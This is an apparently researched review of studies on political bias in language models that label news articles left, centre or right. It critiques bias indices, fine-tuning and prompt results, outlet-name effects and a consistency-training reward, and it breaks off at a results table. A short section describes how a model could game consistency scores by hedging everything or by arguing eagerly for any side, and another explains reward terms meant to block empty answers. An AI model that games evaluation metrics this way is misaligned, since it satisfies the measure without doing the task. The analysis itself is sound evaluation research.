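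FlipBias may well be uneven in this way. AllSides separates outlets that are fully left or right from those that only lean. In the complete collection, 36% of the right-hand articles come from fully right outlets such as Townhall, while 27% of the left-hand ones come from fully left outlets such as the *Huffington Post*. Lin and colleagues also observe that the left-leaning articles are longer on average and tend to put their slanted sentences near the end. However, some evidence goes against this explanation. When Chen, Wachsmuth and colleagues asked an American news editor to label headlines from four large outlets, the left-leaning outlets were easier to identify. The editor labelled their headlines "left" 3.4 times as often as "right", but labelled the right-leaning outlets' headlines "right" only 1.9 times as often as "left".

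BTI-2 uses only centre articles, so it should help separate political leaning from difficulty in classifying left-leaning articles. A left-leaning model should label more centre articles "right" than "left", but there is no reason to expect this from a model that merely struggles with left-leaning articles. GPT-3.5's BTI-2 was close to zero on both datasets, which fits the difficulty explanation at least as well as the political one. But the model labelled fewer than 5% of centre articles left or right, so there were few mistakes to compare.

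The meaning of "centre" is another problem. AllSides labelled the outlets in FlipBias, not the individual articles, so the scoring counts "centre" as a mistake for a neutral report in a left-leaning newspaper, even though it correctly answers the prompt's question. ABP has labels for individual articles, but only 3.1% of them differ from the outlet's label. Baly and colleagues also explain that "centre" in ABP means a centrist ideology, not an absence of political bias. If the left-leaning outlets in these datasets published more neutral reports than the right-leaning ones, that alone would raise BTI-1.

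The outlet ratings are also open to dispute. CNN's website supplied 776 of the 1,517 centre articles in the complete FlipBias collection, which dates from 10 February 2018. Less than seven weeks later, AllSides moved CNN's website from centre to "lean left". AllSides' *Yes, CNN's Media Bias Has Shifted Left* reports that readers had cast more than 38,000 votes on the old rating, with 49% agreeing and 51% disagreeing. According to AllSides' *CNN Digital*, the rating moved to "left" in 2021 and back to "lean left" in 2023. In a 2024 survey that hid the outlet's name, respondents on the left placed CNN in the centre on average, while those in the centre and on the right placed it slightly left. Under the new rating, about half of FlipBias's centre articles would count as left-leaning, and many of GPT-3.5's "centre" answers would change from correct to incorrect.

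Even experts often failed to see a difference between left-leaning and right-leaning outlets, at least in headlines. Chen, Wachsmuth and colleagues showed three journalism editors 100 pairs of headlines, with one from each side. By majority vote, the editors found opposite slants in only 58 pairs, and they agreed only weakly on this question (a kappa of 0.30).

### Does the index track leaning?

Lin and colleagues also looked for a left lean in GPT-3.5's writing. They gave it the opening of each FlipBias article, asked it to continue, and checked whether the continuation was more similar to the left-leaning or the right-leaning article about the same event. With openings of 20 to 160 tokens, 53% to 55% of the continuations were closer to the left-leaning article. With 320 tokens, the share fell to 41%.

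The result depended on which model measured similarity. A second similarity model gave 50% to 53% for the shorter openings and 58% for the longest. The two models gave different results for which side the longest openings favoured, so the evidence for a left lean is weak.

Results for other models also raise doubts about the index. An untuned Mistral 7B had a BTI-2 of −0.57, which Lin and colleagues interpret as a right-leaning tendency. Röttger and colleagues found that a version of the same model landed on the libertarian left of the Political Compass Test with every multiple-choice wording they tried. The two teams may have used different versions, but the index and the questionnaire could also measure different things.

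The paper's appendix contains what could have been a good test. Lin and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 300 deliberately mislabelled articles, calling centre articles "left" and right-leaning articles "centre", as a right-leaning reader might. If Llama had learned this, it would have labelled most right-leaning articles "centre", and BTI-1 would have become strongly negative. But BTI-1 only moved from 0.04 to 0.02. Llama may have learned little from 300 examples, or it may have begun giving nearly every article the same label. We can't tell, because the paper reports no accuracy for this version.

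### Scores by topic

GPT-3.5's BTI-1 varied widely between topics. FlipBias has no topic labels, so Lin and colleagues had a model write short descriptions of the slant in each article and grouped the descriptions into 152 clusters. The published examples range from 0.44 for the use of quotations and citations to −0.58 for media coverage of the Trump administration.

Most of these clusters are small, with 58 to 103 articles in the published examples. For a cluster of 80 articles divided equally among the three labels, the standard error of BTI-1 is about 0.13. Several of the 152 clusters would therefore score around 0.3 by chance even if the true value were 0.06 in all of them. Scores varied less across ABP's topics, which average 348 articles.

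The −0.58 is probably too extreme to be due to chance. Lin and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 may lean right on the Trump administration. A simpler explanation is that left-leaning outlets criticised Trump openly, which made their articles easy to recognise. Similarly, the cluster about criticism of an amnesty for young immigrants scored 0.29, and such criticism would clearly mark an article as right-leaning.

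### Three training mixes and three kinds of prompt

Untuned GPT-3.5 recognised right-leaning articles more often than left-leaning ones. Lin and colleagues inferred that it lacked a good idea of what makes an article left-leaning, and varied the share of left-leaning articles in its training data. They made three versions, each trained on 300 labelled articles:

- **Left only:** every training article had the label "left".
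- **Left and centre:** the training set mixed these two labels.
- **Balanced mix:** left, centre and right articles each made up a third.

The training articles came from ABP and the test articles from FlipBias. Training made three passes over the data in batches of 32, which is about 30 updates of the model's weights. For comparison, BERT, a small language model from 2018, was also trained on the balanced mix.

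The three prompt methods did not change the model's weights. One added Wikipedia's explanations of left-wing politics, right-wing politics and centrism to the prompt. Another added a few example headlines with their labels. The third added a debiasing statement, "Please ensure that your answer is unbiased and free from reliance on stereotypes."

The scoring follows an earlier paper from the same group, *IndiVec* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2024). It merges left and right into one category, "slanted", and treats centre as "not slanted". Precision, recall and F1 below refer to slanted articles, and all three are percentages, as is macro F1:

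| Method | BTI-1 | BTI-2 | Precision | Recall | F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, untuned | 0.06 | 0.01 | 89.0 | 15.4 | 26.2 | 39.4 |
| Explanations of the labels | 0.03 | 0.00 | 89.3 | 9.4 | 17.0 | 34.3 |
| 3 example headlines | 0.06 | 0.00 | 93.1 | 11.3 | 20.2 | 36.3 |
| 6 example headlines | 0.04 | 0.00 | 92.6 | 9.7 | 17.6 | 34.8 |
| 9 example headlines | 0.04 | 0.00 | 96.9 | 7.7 | 14.3 | 33.1 |
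| Debiasing statement | 0.01 | 0.00 | 91.9 | 6.7 | 12.4 | 31.8 |
| Tuned, left only | 0.00 | −1.00 | 66.7 | 100.0 | 80.0 | 40.0 |
| Tuned, left and centre | −0.17 | −0.41 | 67.8 | 43.0 | 52.6 | 48.0 |
| Tuned, balanced mix | 0.00 | −0.68 | 68.6 | 89.9 | 77.8 | 51.7 |
| BERT, balanced mix | 0.00 | 0.22 | 66.7 | 99.9 | 79.9 | 39.9 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning generally improves performance but introduces more bias, since BTI-1 or BTI-2 moves further from zero. They call the debiasing statement "extremely easy yet effective", though they acknowledge that it lowers accuracy. They also write that example headlines improve performance, but all three sets of headlines lowered F1. They describe these as basic attempts and say that debiasing was not the paper's main purpose.

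### The score for always answering "left"

Two-thirds of the test articles are slanted by this definition, which makes F1 a poor measure of success. A program that answers "left" to everything labels all 3,066 articles as slanted and is correct about 2,044 of them. Its scores are:

- precision = 2,044 / 3,066 = 66.7%
- recall = 2,044 / 2,044 = 100%
- F1 = 2 × 66.7 × 100 / (66.7 + 100) = 80.0%
- macro F1 = (80.0 + 0) / 2 = 40.0%
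- BTI-1 = 0 − 0 = 0
- BTI-2 = 0 − 1 = −1

These are exactly the published results for the left-only version. The match is unsurprising because the answer was "left" in all 300 training examples. Training could reduce the loss by making "left" more likely after any article, and no example penalised this.

The failure doesn't show in the score because a right-leaning article labelled "left" counts as correctly identified as slanted. On the original question of left, centre or right, a program that always answers "left" is correct one time in three. Strangely, its BTI-2 of −1 means it counts as the most right-leaning model possible, while a program that always answered "right" would count as the most left-leaning one, with the same F1 of 80.0%.

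Balanced accuracy is a better measure because a constant classifier always gets 50% with two categories. Lin and colleagues don't report it, but it follows from precision *P* and recall *R*. There are two slanted articles for every centre one, so the share of centre articles that a model wrongly labels as slanted is

*f* = 2*R*(1 − *P*) / *P*

and its balanced accuracy is (*R* + 1 − *f*) / 2. For the balanced mix, *f* is 2 × 0.899 × 0.314 / 0.686 = 0.823, and balanced accuracy is (0.899 + 0.177) / 2 = 0.54. The last two columns of this table are calculations of this kind:

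| Method | Slanted articles labelled as slanted | Centre articles labelled as slanted (computed) | Balanced accuracy (computed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, untuned | 15% | 4% | 56% |
| Debiasing statement | 7% | 1% | 53% |
| Tuned, left only | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Tuned, left and centre | 43% | 41% | 51% |
| Tuned, balanced mix | 90% | 82% | 54% |
| BERT, balanced mix | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-4, untuned | 30% | 11% | 60% |

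By this measure, none of the fine-tuned versions was better than untuned GPT-3.5 at telling slanted articles from centre ones. Fine-tuning mainly changed how often the model called an article slanted. The prompt methods shifted this rate in the opposite direction, and all had a balanced accuracy of 53% to 55%. GPT-4 without debiasing did better than every version of GPT-3.5, although its F1 was only 44.7%.

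### What the balanced mix changed

The balanced mix is the fairest of the three training sets, and the model tuned on it scored a macro F1 of 51.7%, compared with 39.4% for the untuned model. Most of this improvement comes from calling far more articles slanted, not from choosing the right ones. Macro F1 is low for a model that gives every article the same label, but it is also low for one that rarely calls anything slanted. On these articles, tossing a coin would score 48.6%, and a random classifier that called 65% of them slanted would score 50%.

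The model labelled 82% of centre articles as slanted, mostly to the left. Its BTI-2 of −0.68 means that the share labelled "right" was 68 percentage points lower than the share labelled "left", so it must have labelled about 75% of centre articles "left" and 7% "right". The training set contained equal numbers of each label, so the imbalance doesn't simply reproduce one in the training data.

The two datasets may label CNN differently, which could explain part of it. Baly and colleagues published ABP in 2020, after AllSides had moved its rating of CNN to the left. If ABP's labels follow the newer rating, GPT-3.5 may have learned to classify articles like CNN's as left-leaning, which would count as an error on FlipBias, where CNN is rated centre. Breaking down the errors by outlet would test this, but Lin and colleagues don't do so.

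The published scores don't show whether this version could distinguish left-leaning articles from right-leaning ones. Its BTI-1 of zero means only that it labelled equal shares of the two groups "centre". Its F1 would be the same whether it labelled nearly all the right-leaning articles correctly or called most of them "left".

The version trained on left and centre articles shows why the index is unsuitable for comparing these models. Its BTI-1 of −0.17 supposedly means that it leans right. If it answered only "left" or "centre", like its training examples, its scores imply that it labelled about 52% of left-leaning articles, 41% of centre articles and 35% of right-leaning articles "left", which would show a weak but real ability to recognise left-leaning articles. A model that did this perfectly would label every left-leaning article "left" and all others "centre". Its BTI-1 would be −1,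 so the model would appear more right-leaning as it got better at the task.

BERT labelled almost every article left or right, although a third of its training articles were labelled centre. This is why its F1 score is within 0.1 points of the constant classifier's.

### A low index can come from saying "centre"

The debiasing statement reduced BTI-1 from 0.06 to 0.01, but it also reduced the share of slanted articles that GPT-3.5 identified from 15% to 7%. These two changes are connected. For untuned GPT-3.5, "uncertain" answers were equally common for left-leaning and right-leaning articles. When that is so,

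BTI-1 = (share of right articles labelled as slanted) − (share of left articles labelled as slanted)

The untuned model's shares were 18.2% and 12.4%, which gives a BTI-1 of 0.06. Recall is the average of these two shares, so BTI-1 can't exceed twice the recall, which is 0.31 for the untuned model and 0.13 with the debiasing statement. A model that labels everything "centre" would score zero on both BTI-1 and BTI-2, and so would appear perfectly unbiased.

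The statement may still have made GPT-3.5 slightly more even-handed, because BTI-1 fell from about a fifth of its possible maximum to about a fourteenth. Adding three example headlines also made the model call fewer articles slanted, but BTI-1 stayed at 0.06. The evidence for the statement's effect is thin, however, because a BTI-1 of 0.01 is a difference of about ten articles and the standard error is still about 0.02.

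"Uncertain" answers make the comparison harder. The published accuracy and macro F1 can only be reproduced by counting "uncertain" as "not slanted", so the untuned model gets credit for the 37% of centre articles it labelled "uncertain". If those answers counted as wrong, its macro F1 would fall from 39.4% to 34.6%, and its accuracy on the two categories from 42.3% to 29.8%.

The formula for BTI-1, by contrast, counts only "centre" answers. A model that always answers "uncertain" would also score zero on both parts of the index, with a balanced accuracy of 50%. An instruction to be unbiased could plausibly make a model answer "uncertain" more often, but the results table doesn't show how often this happened. Lin and colleagues publish the full table of answers for the untuned model, and a similar table for each method would show this.

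### Fine-tuning with more articles

Fine-tuning can teach GPT-3.5 to classify FlipBias articles. *IndiVec*, by Lin and colleagues, fine-tuned it on the FlipBias training set. They held back 1,228 of the 6,447 articles for testing, so the training set may have had up to 5,200. The tuned model had an F1 of 91.1% and a macro F1 of 89.8%. Judging by the published scores, about 60% of the test articles were slanted, so labelling every article slanted would have given an F1 of about 75% and a macro F1 of about 38%.

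The paper compares fine-tuning with prompting on three other datasets as well. It also tests the IndiVec method itself, which has GPT-3.5 describe the possible slant in a text, finds similar descriptions in a database built from FlipBias, and uses their most common label. The macro F1 scores, in per cent, were:

| Method | FlipBias (articles) | BASIL (sentences) | BABE (sentences) | Media Frames Corpus (articles) |
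|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 43.7 | 46.8 | 51.1 | 37.3 |
| GPT-3.5, a few examples | 49.8 | 50.5 | 54.7 | 49.4 |
| IndiVec | 53.2 | 58.6 | 66.3 | 51.8 |
| GPT-3.5, tuned on FlipBias | 89.8 | 23.9 | 28.2 | 50.3 |

The tuned model was by far the best on FlipBias but by far the worst on single sentences, because it labeled nearly all of them slanted. On BASIL its precision was 20.0%, about the same as the share of slanted sentences in the dataset. On the Media Frames Corpus its F1 was 90.3%, but 84.5% of those articles count as slanted, so labeling every article slanted would give 91.6%.

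The tuned model may have learned to recognise news outlets instead of slant. FlipBias labels depend entirely on the outlet, and large outlets such as Fox News, with 1,061 articles, almost certainly appear in both the training and the test set. Baly and colleagues found that BERT trained on ABP had a macro F1 of 80.2% on articles from outlets in its training data, but only 35.5% on the same articles when they removed those outlets from the training data. Another version of BERT picked the correct outlet out of 73 for 80% of articles, even though the researchers had removed explicit mentions of outlets and authors.

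Chen, Wachsmuth and colleagues found a smaller effect in FlipBias. A simple classifier that used three-word sequences could tell left-leaning from right-leaning articles with 94% accuracy. When they balanced the number of articles from the largest outlets, accuracy fell to 89% for articles and from 76% to 59% for single sentences. A classifier can still recognise the outlets after this balancing, so testing on unseen outlets is a stricter check.

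The *IndiVec* experiment used far more training articles than the later debiasing experiment and took them from the same collection as the test articles, so it's unclear which of these differences made fine-tuning work. It also didn't measure the tuned model's political leaning. Kamal and colleagues did measure leaning in their news experiment, where all four models became more accurate but their economic scores moved in different directions.

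## Later results on fine-tuning for news bias labels

Fine-tuning on three hundred labelled articles was not enough to teach GPT-3.5 to label news as left, centre or right. Fine-tuning on thousands worked, though the model may have learned to recognise outlets. Later experiments show that about 1,000 articles can be enough for a newer model, but they don't show whether the tuned model's mistakes favour one side.

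### GPT-4o-mini tuned on 150 to 2,000 articles

Chatterjee (2026), in *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, compared AllSides labels with labels from language models. One of the models was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, which Chatterjee fine-tuned on AllSides articles in batches of four. The number of updates in this table is a calculation from the batch size:

| Training articles | Passes over the data | Updates (approx.) | Macro F1 |
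|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 51.86 |
| 150 | 3 | 113 | 33.37 |
| 150 | 10 | 375 | 28.03 |
| 300 | 3 | 225 | 25.04 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 750 | 69.23 |
| 2,000 | 3 | 1,500 | 69.37 |

Fine-tuning on 150 or 300 articles made the model score much worse than it had before fine-tuning, while 1,000 articles raised its score by 17 points. Using 2,000 articles added almost nothing more. The smaller sets probably failed because they had too few different articles, rather than because the model was trained too little, since ten passes over 150 articles involved more updates than three passes over 300 and still left the model far below its starting point. Chatterjee reports no ten-pass run with a larger set.

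The exact figures are uncertain. Elsewhere the paper gives different scores, 72.48 for the best tuned model and 50.07 for the untuned one, without explaining the discrepancy. Chatterjee screened GPT variants on only 100 articles and doesn't give the size of the test set behind the tuning results. If it was also 100, each score has a standard error of roughly five points. The gain from 1,000 articles would still be too large to attribute to chance, but the drop from 33 to 25 might not be.

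### What a score of 25 suggests

With three equally common labels, random guessing gives a macro F1 of 33.3 and a constant classifier gets 16.7. The model trained on 300 articles falls between them, which suggests label collapse: the model gives nearly every article the same label. A confusion matrix, which counts how often a model gives each answer for each true label, would settle the matter. Chatterjee doesn't publish one. These two invented models, tested on 100 articles of each kind, both have a macro F1 of about 25:

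| True label | Model A: "left" | "centre" | "right" | Model B: "left" | "centre" | "right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 88 | 6 | 6 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Centre | 91 | 8 | 1 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Right | 91 | 1 | 8 | 50 | 25 | 25 |

Model A has collapsed to "left". Model B uses all three labels equally often but is right less often than random guessing would be, so it must have learned something and applied it wrongly. That is unlikely to happen by accident, so collapse is the more likely explanation. Complete collapse is also possible if the test set was uneven, since a classifier that always chose the same label would score 25.0 if that label covered 60% of the articles.

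The matrix would be just as useful for the successful runs, because macro F1 doesn't show which side a model's mistakes favour. Chatterjee also didn't give the tuned model a political questionnaire, so its leaning is unknown by either measure.

The paper also doesn't say whether the test articles came from outlets that were in the training set. Baly and colleagues found that BERT's score fell by more than half on unseen outlets, so testing GPT-4o-mini on unseen outlets could give a considerably different result.

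### Does praise for a politician change the label?

Chatterjee mainly asked whether an article's sentiment towards a topic causes readers or models to see the article as left or right. Llama 3.3 70B scored the sentiment towards people and concepts in 9,830 articles, and Chatterjee grouped the scores by AllSides topic. Chatterjee used the same scores throughout and changed only the source of the political labels: AllSides, GPT-4o-mini before tuning, GPT-4o-mini after tuning, or Llama itself.

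The analysis used double machine learning, a statistical method that first predicts both the label and the sentiment from the topics an article covers. It then tests whether the unpredicted part of the sentiment explains the unpredicted part of the label:

*Y* − *Ŷ* = θ · (*F* − *F̂*) + error

*Y* is the label (0 for left, 1 for centre, 2 for right), *F* is the sentiment, and *Ŷ* and *F̂* are the predictions. The effect θ is how far the label moves when sentiment rises by one standard deviation. Six of the 20 topics had a significant effect with all four sets of labels:

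| Topic | AllSides | GPT-4o-mini, untuned | GPT-4o-mini, tuned | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | +0.043 | +0.086 | +0.045 | +0.106 |
| Republican Party | +0.037 | +0.046 | +0.028 | +0.050 |
| Healthcare | −0.029 | −0.032 | −0.031 | −0.042 |
| Barack Obama | −0.038 | −0.049 | −0.038 | −0.057 |
| Hillary Clinton | −0.044 | −0.060 | −0.048 | −0.063 |
| Democratic Party | −0.046 | −0.054 | −0.047 | −0.051 |

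Warmer coverage of Trump goes with a label further to the right, and warmer coverage of Obama goes with one further to the left. The effects are small. For Trump, the AllSides label moves by about 4% of the distance between adjacent labels.

Chatterjee concludes that untuned models inflate these effects two- to threefold and that tuning brings them back to the human scale. The two- to threefold figure holds only for Trump. On the other five topics, the untuned models' effects are 1.1 to 1.5 times the AllSides ones. The conclusion about tuning is better supported, although tuning overshot on the Republican Party.

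The claim that sentiment *causes* the labels is harder to accept. Chatterjee did not edit any articles to change their sentiment, and the analysis doesn't control for the outlet, as the paper acknowledges. A conservative outlet may praise Trump and also have a "right" rating, which would link sentiment to the label even if nobody at AllSides considered the article's tone. Llama's effects may be larger partly because the same model judged both the sentiment and the politics.

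The outlet could also explain the smaller effects in the AllSides labels. If an article's label mostly follows its publisher, it will depend only loosely on the article's content. An untuned model has to rely more on the text, so its labels should follow sentiment more closely. In that case, tuning taught the model to imitate a labelling system that depends less on individual articles, rather than correcting an exaggerated reaction to Trump.

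### Newer models without fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is still useful for predicting AllSides labels, despite the arrival of newer models. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a few worked examples, then tested them on 12,000 articles, a third with each label. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest macro F1 at 46.2, followed by GPT-5 at 44.8 and Gemini 3 Pro at 43.3. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 28.9, below random guessing. All the commercial models overused "centre". GPT-4o-mini is older than these models, which date from 2025 or earlier, but it scored over 20 points higher than the best of them after training on 1,000 articles from a similar collection.

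The prompt may explain some of that gap. In *The Explanation Makes Sense* by Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), the older GPT-4o reached an F1 of 60 on the same AllSides collection when the prompt included a short definition of each label and no examples. In the earlier debiasing experiment by Lin and colleagues, adding examples to the prompt made GPT-3.5 label fewer articles as left or right.

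Overusing "centre" might also be a reasonable response to neutral reports from partisan outlets. Wang and colleagues had two trained researchers label 60 short news extracts. Both used "centre" more often than AllSides did, but they still matched its label for the publisher 90% and 82% of the time. The GPT labels shown to study participants for the same extracts matched only about half the time. The researchers may have had an advantage if they knew that each label applied to a third of the extracts, but AllSides' labels still don't seem noisy enough to explain all of the models' errors.

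Prompting did much better on NewsLean, a dataset with political labels for individual articles. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Qwen3.5-27B labelled 70.7% of the articles correctly without fine-tuning, while two fine-tuned versions of ModernBERT, a much smaller model, labelled 50% and 59% correctly. A general model may need less training when the labels describe the text rather than the publisher, but the datasets differ in other ways.

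### The name of the outlet

Models can use an outlet's reputation even when they have the article in front of them. For *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models*, Park and Kim (2025) had six models label 4,500 AllSides articles, first without a source and then with each of nine outlet names attached. The same article might appear as the work of the *Guardian*, BBC News or Breitbart. With left as −1, centre as 0 and right as +1, the shift for an article is

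shift = label with the outlet's name − label without it

An article whose label changes from "centre" to "right" when it is attributed to Breitbart has a shift of +1. Since the text is identical, only the outlet's name can explain a consistent shift.

Park and Kim summarise the shifts in two scores. Absolute sensitivity is the average size of the shift, ignoring direction, divided by 2, the largest possible shift. Agreement coherence is the share of the three outlet groups (left, centre and right) whose names have the expected effect. Left-leaning names should move an article left, right-leaning names should move it right, and centrist names should barely move it. A model that ignores names scores 0 on sensitivity and 0.33 on agreement, because it passes only the centrist test.

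They then tried to reduce the effect by having GPT-4.1 repeatedly rewrite the prompt. After each attempt, GPT-4.1 received the scores for ten centrist articles and proposed a new version. These are the results on the full AllSides sample:

| Model | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.439 | 0.385 | 0.605 | 0.088 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.426 | 0.133 | 0.525 | 0.441 |
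| Phi-4 14B | 0.468 | 0.228 | 0.482 | 0.330 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.358 | 0.209 | 0.414 | 0.399 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.479 | 0.178 | 0.540 | 0.480 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.266 | 0.094 | 0.532 | 0.364 |

The initial effect was large. Even for GPT-4.1, which had the lowest sensitivity (0.266), the average shift was about half a label. Invented names also shifted labels. Right-leaning ones such as "Constitution Today" moved Gemma's labels 0.35 to the right on average. The models must therefore react to the wording of a name as well as to what they know about real outlets.

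Qwen's two figures after the rewrite are probably in the wrong order. A sensitivity of 0.385 would mean that its labels still moved by more than three-quarters of a step on average, but Park and Kim say the model became insensitive to names. If swapped, the figures would be close to the 0.100 and 0.400 that Qwen scored on the ten articles in the last round of rewriting, and they would fit the pattern of the other models. Swapping them would not change Park and Kim's combined score, which is the root mean square of the two.

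If so, the rewritten prompt greatly reduced the influence of names. But Park and Kim don't report whether the models labelled articles correctly before or after the change. Under the final prompt, the model should answer "centre" unless one side's loaded language clearly dominates. A model that always answered "centre" would get the ideal scores of 0 and 0.33 while labelling only a third of the 4,500 articles correctly. The rewriting process could not penalise this, because "centre" was the right answer for all ten of its articles. The prompt also describes an elaborate system of weighted sums, but the model had to answer with a single letter, so it could not write out the arithmetic.

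Accuracy on AllSides labels would be a flawed test of this mitigation. The labels largely match the publisher's usual leaning, so a model can score higher by judging the outlet instead of the article, and a fairer model could score lower. When Wang and colleagues added a list of outlets and their usual leanings to the prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 62% to 68%. Labels from readers who had not seen the outlet's name would avoid this problem.

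### Specialist classifiers

*ChatGPT v.s. Media Bias* (Wen and Younes, 2024) compared an untuned GPT-3.5 with three small models, BART, ConvBERT and GPT-2, on six tasks from the Media Bias Identification Benchmark, a collection of existing datasets. Each small model was fine-tuned on about 7,000 to 39,000 examples per task. On gender bias, GPT-3.5 had an F1 of 0.49 and the small models about 0.82. On fake news, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50 and the small models 0.67 to 0.71. GPT-3.5 came close on text-level context bias, which concerns how wording shapes a reader's view. It also came close on hate speech when each dataset counted equally (0.82, against 0.84 to 0.87), but across all the texts together it scored 0.69 and the small models about 0.87.

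Wen and Younes suggest that the small models did better because they had learned how the human labellers decided. That is plausible, but GPT-3.5 also had poor instructions. In the fake news task, it was asked about emotional language and logical fallacies, not whether the text was false. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest.

In more recent work, fine-tuning still does better in most cases. Maggini, Merzougui and colleagues, in *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?*, found that it consistently beat several kinds of prompting across ten datasets, two of which label news as left, centre or right. On political bias, fine-tuned generative models with roughly 7 to 12 billion parameters did best, ahead of the smaller BERT-style classifiers. The prompted models were of the same modest size, so the results don't show how a leading commercial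 model would do.

BABE is the most common benchmark for detecting whether a single sentence is slanted, and the best credible score on it is about 0.85. *Zero-Shot versus Fine-Tuned Transformers for Sentence-Level Media Bias Detection* (Fahs, Berjawi and Khatoun, 2026) reports a macro F1 of 0.85 for RoBERTa fine-tuned with a form of LoRA. *HierBias* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.853 for a system that also uses the sentence's context.

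*To Bias or Not to Bias* (Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh, 2025) reports the highest published figure, 0.926, for a fine-tuned RoBERTa model. Its table gives an earlier RoBERTa result of 0.799 on the same data, and better settings seem unlikely to account for such a large gap. Ghosh et al. write that they tuned the model on the full dataset, so unless they retrained it for each round of testing, its training data included the test sentences. *HierBias* lists the same system at 0.831.

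A good score on BABE doesn't carry over well to datasets that define slant differently. When Fahs and colleagues tested their RoBERTa on BASIL without further training, its macro F1 fell from 0.85 to 0.70. BASIL's labels also cover slant that comes from the choice of facts, while BABE's focus on wording.

BABE scores don't show a classifier's political leaning either. The benchmark records the source of each sentence, so researchers could compare false alarms on sentences from left-leaning and right-leaning outlets, but neither Fahs and colleagues nor Ghosh and colleagues report that comparison.

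## Training models to treat both sides equally

The debiasing experiments described so far tried to bring a model's answers, or its mistakes on news articles, closer to the political centre. Consistency training, which Phan and colleagues published in May 2026, instead rewards a model for describing left-wing and right-wing subjects in the same way and helping equally with both, whatever it would choose if asked for its own view. After training on about 1,000 prompts, a 14-billion-parameter model treated the two sides much more equally on both the researchers' own test and Anthropic's. They didn't test how the training affected the model's accuracy.

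### Fifty matched topics

To test the models, the researchers pair 50 left-coded subjects with right-coded counterparts, such as Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan, gun control with Second Amendment rights, and the grocery chain Whole Foods with the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel. They put both subjects in a pair into the same request, such as "Argue that gun control is bad" and "Argue that Second Amendment rights are bad". With five request templates and four judgements (good, bad, right and wrong), each model writes 50 × 5 × 4 = 1,000 pairs of answers.

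A judge model, GPT-5.5, gives two scores:

- **Sentiment Consistency** measures equal rhetoric. The judge reads both answers together and looks for 38 techniques, such as scare quotes or writing that one side "noted" something while the other "claimed" it. It gives the pair 0 for equal treatment, 1 for a slight difference and 2 for a clear one.
- **Helpfulness Consistency** measures whether the model does what the request asks. The judge reads each answer separately and gives it 0 (unhelpful), 1 (partly helpful) or 2 (helpful).

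Both averages become percentages, and higher is better. The judge also records which side each pair favours, but the results tables leave this out, so a low sentiment score doesn't show that a model leans left.

The second score's name is misleading because the score measures average helpfulness, not consistency. A model that helped with every left-coded subject and no right-coded one would score 50%, the same as a model that gave partly helpful answers to everything. Only a score near 100% guarantees nearly equal help. At 95%, average helpfulness can differ between the two sides by at most 10 percentage points.

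### How a model could game each score

Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, fits the pattern of a model that hedges everything. Its sentiment score of 48.6% was the highest of any model except the researchers' own, but its helpfulness score of 24.4% was the lowest.

The opposite shortcut is to argue eagerly for whatever position the user requests. Phan and colleagues write that a model doing this will score badly on sentiment because each answer on its own is manipulative. But they instruct their judge to check only whether the two answers differ, so two equally manipulative answers should pass. Grok 4.1 Fast came close to doing this on the "Argue that" requests. It scored 99.5% on helpfulness and 71.0% on sentiment, higher than the trained model's 96.1% and 60.5%.

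### A thousand training prompts

The training topics came from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. A language model narrowed about 1,000 entries to roughly 500 that have a clear left and right side in American or Western politics. From these, the researchers made two sets of 500 prompts. Prompts in the first set ask for a one-sided answer, for example about how good stricter gun laws are for public safety. Prompts in the second set are open-ended, such as "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi".

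For each open question, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote two reference answers, called anchors. It was told to write one as a secret left-wing activist and the other as a secret right-wing activist, and to appear neutral and make no false claims in both. The anchors mark the ends of a five-point scale. During training, Gemini also scored each new answer on this scale, with 3 as the balanced midpoint.

The researchers trained Qwen3-14B using LoRA and GRPO, a type of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt. One half of the training rewards helpfulness on every request, and the other rewards balance in every description. Neither half compares answers about opposing subjects, but if both succeed fully, the model should treat those subjects similarly.

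### Why the reward multiplies its terms

The reward for an answer depends on the type of prompt:

reward = *r*_help(*h*) for a one-sided request

reward = *r*_bias(*b*) × *r*_aux(*s*) for an open question

Here *h* is the judge's helpfulness score from 0 to 5. Refusals and evasions get a reward between −4 and −0.5, while a helpful answer with specific evidence gets 1. An answer that also addresses strong counterarguments in a measured tone gets the maximum reward of 2.

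For open questions, *b* is the answer's position between the anchors, and *s* records whether the answer has substance and reaches a real conclusion. The products are:

| | Empty or broken (× 0) | Substantive but fence-sitting (× 1) | Substantive with a conclusion (× 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (4) | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Somewhat slanted (2) | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Strongly slanted (1) | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Adding the two terms would give a balanced but empty answer 4 + 0 = 4 points out of 7, so the model could earn more than half of the reward without writing anything of substance. Multiplying them gives that answer zero. Multiplying also makes balance worth more in a better answer. Moving from strongly slanted to balanced adds 9 points to a substantive answer with a conclusion, but only 3 to an answer that avoids taking a position.

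The scores also reflect a judgement that reaching a conclusion matters more than perfect balance. A somewhat slanted answer with a conclusion gets 6, while a perfectly balanced answer without one gets 4. A developer who wanted a more reserved chatbot could change the scores.

### Results for Qwen3-14B

All the scores below are percentages, and the last column is the researchers' own run of Anthropic's even-handedness test:

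| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency | Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, before | 20.9 | 51.6 | 82 |
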